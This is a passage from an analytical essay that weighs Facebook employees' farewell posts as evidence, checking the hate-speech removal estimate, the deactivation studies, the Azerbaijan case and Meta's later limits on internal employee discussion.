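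Facebook never said publicly what came of the proposal, and Kaplan's authority grew. In January 2025 he replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's top policy executive, and within a week or so he was explaining the company's looser speech rules on the television program *Fox and Friends*, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The departing staff had asked for nearly the opposite of a lobbying chief who presents changes to the moderation rules. As of late 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced a separation.

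### Did Facebook delete less than 5% of hate speech?

Published figures are enough to reconstruct the most quoted factual claim in the notes, made by the data scientist who had worked on violence and incitement. The data scientist wrote that people post 5 billion items a day and that about 1 in 1,000 breaks the hate speech rules, or 5 million a day. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020. Over 92 days, that is about 240,000 a day, or 4.8% of 5 million.

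The share that Facebook deleted would be lower still because, as NDTV notes, "taking action" also covers putting a warning over a post, disabling an account or referring a case to an outside agency.

The estimate is consistent with Facebook's claim that it found about 95% of hate speech before users reported it, because that percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on. A company could find 95 of 100 removed posts itself and still miss thousands of others.

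Rosen objected that the calculation "incorrectly compares views and content", and he was right about the mismatch. Facebook's published figure of 0.10% to 0.11% is for prevalence, the share of all content *views* that are of rule-breaking content, but the note seems to treat it as a share of posts.

Suppose 10,000 posts get 100 views each on average, for a million views in all, and 1,000 of those views are of hate speech. Prevalence is 0.1%. If a hateful post also gets 100 views, there are ten hateful posts, or 1 in 1,000, and the note's method works. If each gets 1,000 views there is only one, and if each gets ten views there are a hundred. Applied to Facebook's numbers, the same reasoning gives very different answers:

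| Audience of a hateful post, compared with the average post | Hateful posts per day | Share Facebook acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 50 million | 0.5% |
| The same | 5 million | 4.8% |
| Ten times | 500,000 | 48% |

(The daily totals here include posts that Facebook later removed.)

The 5% figure therefore depends on an assumption about reach that prevalence alone can't confirm. The true figure could be higher or lower, but for Facebook to have caught even half of the hate speech, hateful posts would have needed about ten times the audience of ordinary ones, which the company is unlikely to have wanted to argue. According to BuzzFeed News, the data scientist anticipated the objection about reach in the note and said that it did not change the conclusion.

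Other internal estimates are in the same range. One of Haugen's complaints to the securities regulator cites records showing that Facebook removed as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2021). Silicon Republic's *8 SEC complaints filed by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* mentions internal documents with a figure of "less than 5pc", though that figure may come from the farewell note itself. CBS News reports that a researcher estimated less than 1% for Afghanistan. It is safe to say that Facebook caught a small minority of hate speech, but "less than 5%", though a reasonable estimate, is more precise than the data can support.

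### Does leaving Facebook make people less partisan?

The core data scientist's evidence that Facebook harms politics was a randomized trial in which paying people to stay off Facebook for a month reduced their negative partisan feelings by about 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person from the median to being less negative than about 54% of people.

The description fits *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid randomly chosen US users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left became less polarized in their views on policy. The note relied on a less certain result, that their feelings about the other party also softened slightly. That change was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

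A larger study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, appeared in 2024 and is listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. It involved nearly 20,000 Facebook users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation had almost no effect on partisan feelings or policy views, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have been detected.

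The data scientist could not have known this in 2020, but it removes most of the experimental support for the claim. The claim could still be true, because someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it and under politicians who campaign on it. If the platform changes how parties and newsrooms behave, those changes also affect people who quit, and comparing them with those who stayed would miss that effect.

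### Was Azerbaijan's ruling party behind the fake accounts?

Zhang's accusation about Azerbaijan is the best supported, because Facebook confirmed the core of it. In October 2020, a few weeks after she posted her memo, the company announced that it had removed several hundred accounts and more than 7,000 pages there, which it linked to the ruling party's youth organisation. Zhang had traced many of the pages to the party's district branches, so she and Facebook differed on which part of the party was responsible.

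The announcement came more than a year after Zhang first reported the operation, which also fits her complaint about delay. It doesn't show whether her memo sped up the company's response. Facebook had begun to investigate before she left, but by October the press had the story as well.

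## How much weight a farewell note can bear

Outsiders can check few claims in the notes as closely as the one about Azerbaijan. To judge the rest, they have to consider what the writers were in a position to know, whom they were writing for, and what they stood to gain.

The best reason to trust farewell notes is their audience. A badge post went to tens of thousands of colleagues, some of whom used the same dashboards or had sat in the same meetings, so anyone who invented a figure risked being corrected by the people who had produced the real one. But this check only works if the writer is still there to answer. Muffett advises people to post a couple of days before they leave, so that they can correct mistakes and take questions. Zhang posted on her last day, so she had already left by the time Facebook restored her memo.

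It is also hard to see what the writers gained. Zhang gave up her severance to stay free to speak, and most of the others tried to avoid attention. They had some reason to worry about reprisals, because BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook had fired another employee for documenting favorable treatment of conservative pages. (A spokesperson called this "a false characterization of events".)

People with nothing to gain can still have a grievance, though. Zhang had just lost her job. The core data scientist had watched a dozen proposals fail, and someone who quits a good job on principle has a reason to remember the principle as clear-cut. Departing employees also saw only part of each decision. A data scientist knows that a proposal was rejected, but may never hear what the lawyers said or what another team's test found. For instance, Rosen's worry about sabotage does not appear in the published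 parts of the note that drew on the Hate Bait dashboard. So the notes are better evidence of what happened to a proposal than of why it happened.

The notes are also a selected sample, because disillusioned people are more likely to leave, only some of them write critical notes, only some of those notes leak, and reporters quote the sharpest lines. Muffett disliked selective quotation, so he agreed to talk to Levy only on condition that he could publish the transcript. He also complained that the press told only one side of the story, and Levy answered that the other side can be hard to get when it isn't candid. Seven notes chosen in this way cannot show how common the writers' experience was. They can still show that a particular event, such as a veto, happened, even if many other colleagues left happy.

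Some of the corroboration comes from the same self-selected group. Boland, who had overseen market and product strategy, told CBS News that Haugen's documents accurately reflected his own experience of more than a decade at the company. He was senior enough to see more of the decisions than most of the writers did, but he too had quit over his concerns about Facebook.

Departing workers sometimes change their minds about the company after they leave. Muffett left in 2016 thinking that Facebook treated encryption in Messenger as little more than a box to tick. In 2019 the company announced that it would encrypt all private messages, and he later marked the complaint as "since rectified". By 2021 he thought that most people who demanded that Facebook "do more" had no measure of how much it was already doing. Zhang became more critical of the company after she left.

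### Casual posts and considered ones

In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, an October 2021 interview with the journalist Casey Newton, a former integrity worker argued more broadly against relying on leaked posts. The worker said most of what the press called documents were posts and comment threads, and that anyone at Facebook could post about anything, whether or not they knew much about it. According to the worker, a lot of the "internal debate" was people "procrastinating from doing their real job" who had seen an announcement in their Workplace feed and wanted to weigh in, though most of them had no part in the decision.

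Some posts deserved far more trust than others, but the redactions removed names and therefore job titles, so readers could not easily tell which. The worker wanted reporters to add more context, without dismissing the papers as unimportant. Newton included his own coverage in the criticism.

Little of this applies to a badge post. People don't write 6,600 words about Honduras and Azerbaijan to put off other work, and they don't usually dash off the one message all their colleagues will remember them by. The argument applies much better to the comments underneath. It also somewhat weakens the notes' claims about executives, because a careful writer may still be describing a meeting they did not attend.

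The redaction problem depends on how the note came out. BuzzFeed News knew who its writers were and could report their teams and, in some cases, how long they had worked there. For the integrity employee who wrote of feeling "increasingly gaslit", readers have four years' service and a broad area of work to go on. (Newton's source is anonymous too, so readers have the same difficulty judging how typical that person's view of Workplace was.)

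According to The Verge's *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), Facebook managers later told some researchers to make clear which parts of their work they could defend with data and which were opinion. The same distinction is useful for reading farewell notes. By that standard, the data scientist's list of ten pages is data, while the "straight line" from Trump's post to later shootings is opinion.

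### The company's defense and Levy's reply

Facebook's fullest answer came in September 2021 from Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs. He was responding to the Wall Street Journal's series rather than to the farewell notes, but the accusation was much the same. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) called it "just plain false" that Facebook did research and then systematically ignored inconvenient findings. He wrote that research produces some ideas worth pursuing and others "where the tradeoffs against other important considerations are worse than the proposed fix", and that rejecting some of them did not mean teams had stopped looking for improvements. He said the purpose of the research was "to hold up a mirror to ourselves", and that it would be worrying if a company did none. He also accused the Journal of building its case from cherry-picked quotations.

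The following month, Zuckerberg asked in a post quoted by ABC News (2021) why Facebook would have created "an industry-leading research program" if it wanted to ignore research.

The company also pointed to its spending. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* reports that the company had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. It also reports that safety specialists now worked inside product teams, that new products had to pass an integrity review, and that Facebook was removing 15 times as much hate speech as when it first reported the figure in 2017.

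Levy replied in his WIRED article on badge posts that the departures contradict the defense that the research existed to guide fixes, since the people doing it were leaving over fixes that were not adopted.

This is a good answer to Zuckerberg. A company can set up a research program in good faith and then find the results too expensive to act on, so the program's existence is weak evidence of how leaders use it. The people who work in the program are better placed to know.

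Farewell notes are weaker evidence against Clegg, who had already conceded that Facebook turned down some of its researchers' ideas. A researcher whose proposal is rejected for a good reason may leave just as angry as one whose proposal is rejected for a bad one, so we can't judge the rejections from the resignations alone. We can judge them from the reasons people gave at the time, which in the documented vetoes included complaints from politicians and a drop in use of the app. Clegg's phrase "other important considerations" is broad enough to cover both, so his statement and the notes could all be accurate. The remaining dispute is whether a publisher's anger should count as an important consideration, which Clegg did not address.

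Some evidence supported him. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that posts attracting "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. The ranking system had originally counted such a reaction as five times as valuable as a like. The company eventually responded to this inconvenient research by cutting the weight to zero.

The spending is good evidence against the claim that Facebook did not care at all, but Zhang, for one, never made that claim. It doesn't answer the complaint about vetoes, because lobbyists can still overrule a well-funded department. Meta had only about 63,000 employees in late 2021, so the headcount of 40,000 almost certainly includes many outside contractors. And if Facebook started out catching a very small share of hate speech, fifteen times that could still be a small share.

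Newer evidence makes Clegg's account of the research harder to accept in full. In the same month that he defended it, Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to users' mental health, according to newly released documents described in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). He was only asking, and about mental health rather than hate speech or elections, but the question suggests that leaders also saw the research as a liability once outsiders could read it. In a deposition that jurors in New Mexico heard in 2026, Zuckerberg played down the significance of many internal findings, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. Individual studies can be weak, as Clegg also said, but it is awkward for the company to cite its research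 program as proof of seriousness and then tell a court that many of the findings matter little.

### Were the critics typical?

The departing staff were not alone in their concerns. More than 49,000 employees responded to Facebook's twice-yearly survey in October 2020. Only 51% said the company was having a positive impact on the world, and 56% gave a favorable answer about its leadership. The New York Times, which also saw the results, reported that pride in the company and intent to stay had fallen. The most common written comments were about hate speech and misinformation, along with a worry that leaders were focusing on the wrong metrics, according to Inverse's *Facebook employees aren't impressed with its election preparation*.

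The 51% in October was only 5.5 points below the previous year's result, according to the BuzzFeed report quoted in Platformer's *The platforms hold their breath*. It looked like a collapse because the figure in May had been 74%, but May seems to have been the exception. The Information reported that a year later, after Haugen's disclosures had begun, the figure was 50%, just three points lower than in 2018. More than 57,000 of Meta's employees answered that survey, so a low response rate can't explain the result. Neither the farewell notes nor the leaks seem to have changed employees' general opinion much.

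The half who did not say yes were not all critics, either. In 2021 they included people who thought Facebook's effect was neutral.

None of this shows what integrity staff thought, because the published results cover the whole company and aren't broken down by team. Civic Integrity's roughly 300 people would have made up about 0.6% of the respondents in 2020, so if all of them had switched from yes to no, the total would have moved by less than a percentage point. Many respondents were also new. Zuckerberg said that December that about 20,000 employees had joined during the year and never seen the office, whereas the note writers whose length of service is known had worked there for at least two years.

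The question was also different. A person can believe that Facebook does more good than harm and still think its lobbyists have too much say over moderation, or believe the opposite on both counts.

### How the company received the criticism

The December 2020 notes started an argument on Workplace. In a group called "Let's Fix Facebook", one employee asked how far the leadership was "hearing and responding to these criticisms". Others worried that more people would follow the four in leaving. On 6 January 2021, as Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, another employee brought up the farewell posts of "trusted, experienced and loved colleagues", in a passage Nieman Lab quoted. This is useful evidence of how people who knew the writers saw the notes. Former employees said management had grown tired of Civic Integrity's criticism by the time it broke up the team.

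The company was already restricting what staff could discuss. The day before the November election, BuzzFeed News described internal political discussion as "muzzled", in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Inside Facebook The Day Before The Presidential Election*. In the week of the December notes, leaders repeatedly told staff not to discuss the antitrust cases against Facebook because lawyers might obtain the messages. A compulsory training course advised people to talk through "complicated issues" in person or by video. This may have been sensible legal advice, but it meant less of the company's reasoning would be in writing to check later.

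Facebook restricted access further in October 2021, after Haugen's leaks, by making Workplace groups on platform safety and election integrity private. An engineering director attributed the change to "an increase in the number of Integrity-related leaks", according to The Independent. The company said that leaks hurt morale and could put employees at risk, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. A new system, the "Integrity Umbrella", kept a list of integrity staff and let them into the private groups automatically. Several employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Haugen, who had worked in integrity. Colleagues from other departments were kept out, so they could no longer compare a farewell note with the discussions behind it.

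In 2022 Meta banned discussion of "very disruptive" topics at work. By 2024 its internal speech rules, the Community Engagement Expectations, covered politics, health and weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that a data scientist said the company had locked her out of its systems for two months after she raised concerns about the Israel-Gaza conflict.

In January 2025, Meta deleted employees' criticism of a new board member, UFC president Dana White, who had been filmed slapping his wife. It also removed some posts asking why the criticism was gone. 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White* quotes the company telling staff that "insulting, criticizing, or antagonizing our colleagues or Board members" broke the rules. Muffett had praised the company for leaving his note up for five years. Under a rule worded like this one, a badge post that criticized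 Kaplan by name might be deleted the same day.

Employees continued to dissent. When Meta loosened its public speech rules the same week, one wrote on Workplace, "I wish I could resign in protest, but I've already resigned" (Fortune, 2025). By the end of the month the company was warning that it would fire leakers (Fortune, 2025). In February Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, told an internal critic of the company's changes to "consider working elsewhere" (Dorisca, 2025).

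Departing employees still write critical farewell notes, but the recent public ones are not about integrity work. In July 2025 a researcher leaving Meta's AI division wrote one about fear and confusion there, according to HRKatha's *Internal criticism hits Meta’s AI division amid growing discontent*. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* describes staff protests in 2026 against job cuts, forced transfers and software that recorded their keystrokes. No critical badge post by integrity staff from 2025 or 2026 appears to have become public. This could be because departing integrity staff had less to complain about, or because they feared for their severance and references.

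The most prominent recent departure from the moderation side was friendly. In March 2026, Monika Bickert, the longtime head of content policy, announced in an internal post seen by Reuters (2026) that she was leaving for Harvard Law School and had long wanted to teach. She had often defended the company in public, so her note, like Zhang's, is not a random sample.

Some people now post critical goodbyes in public instead. After the layoffs of May 2026, IBTimes UK quoted a former designer who had told Instagram followers that no amount of money could fix "the feeling of your soul slowly dying". Posts like this reach more people than badge posts did, but their writers can't safely include internal figures, and few readers could correct a mistake.
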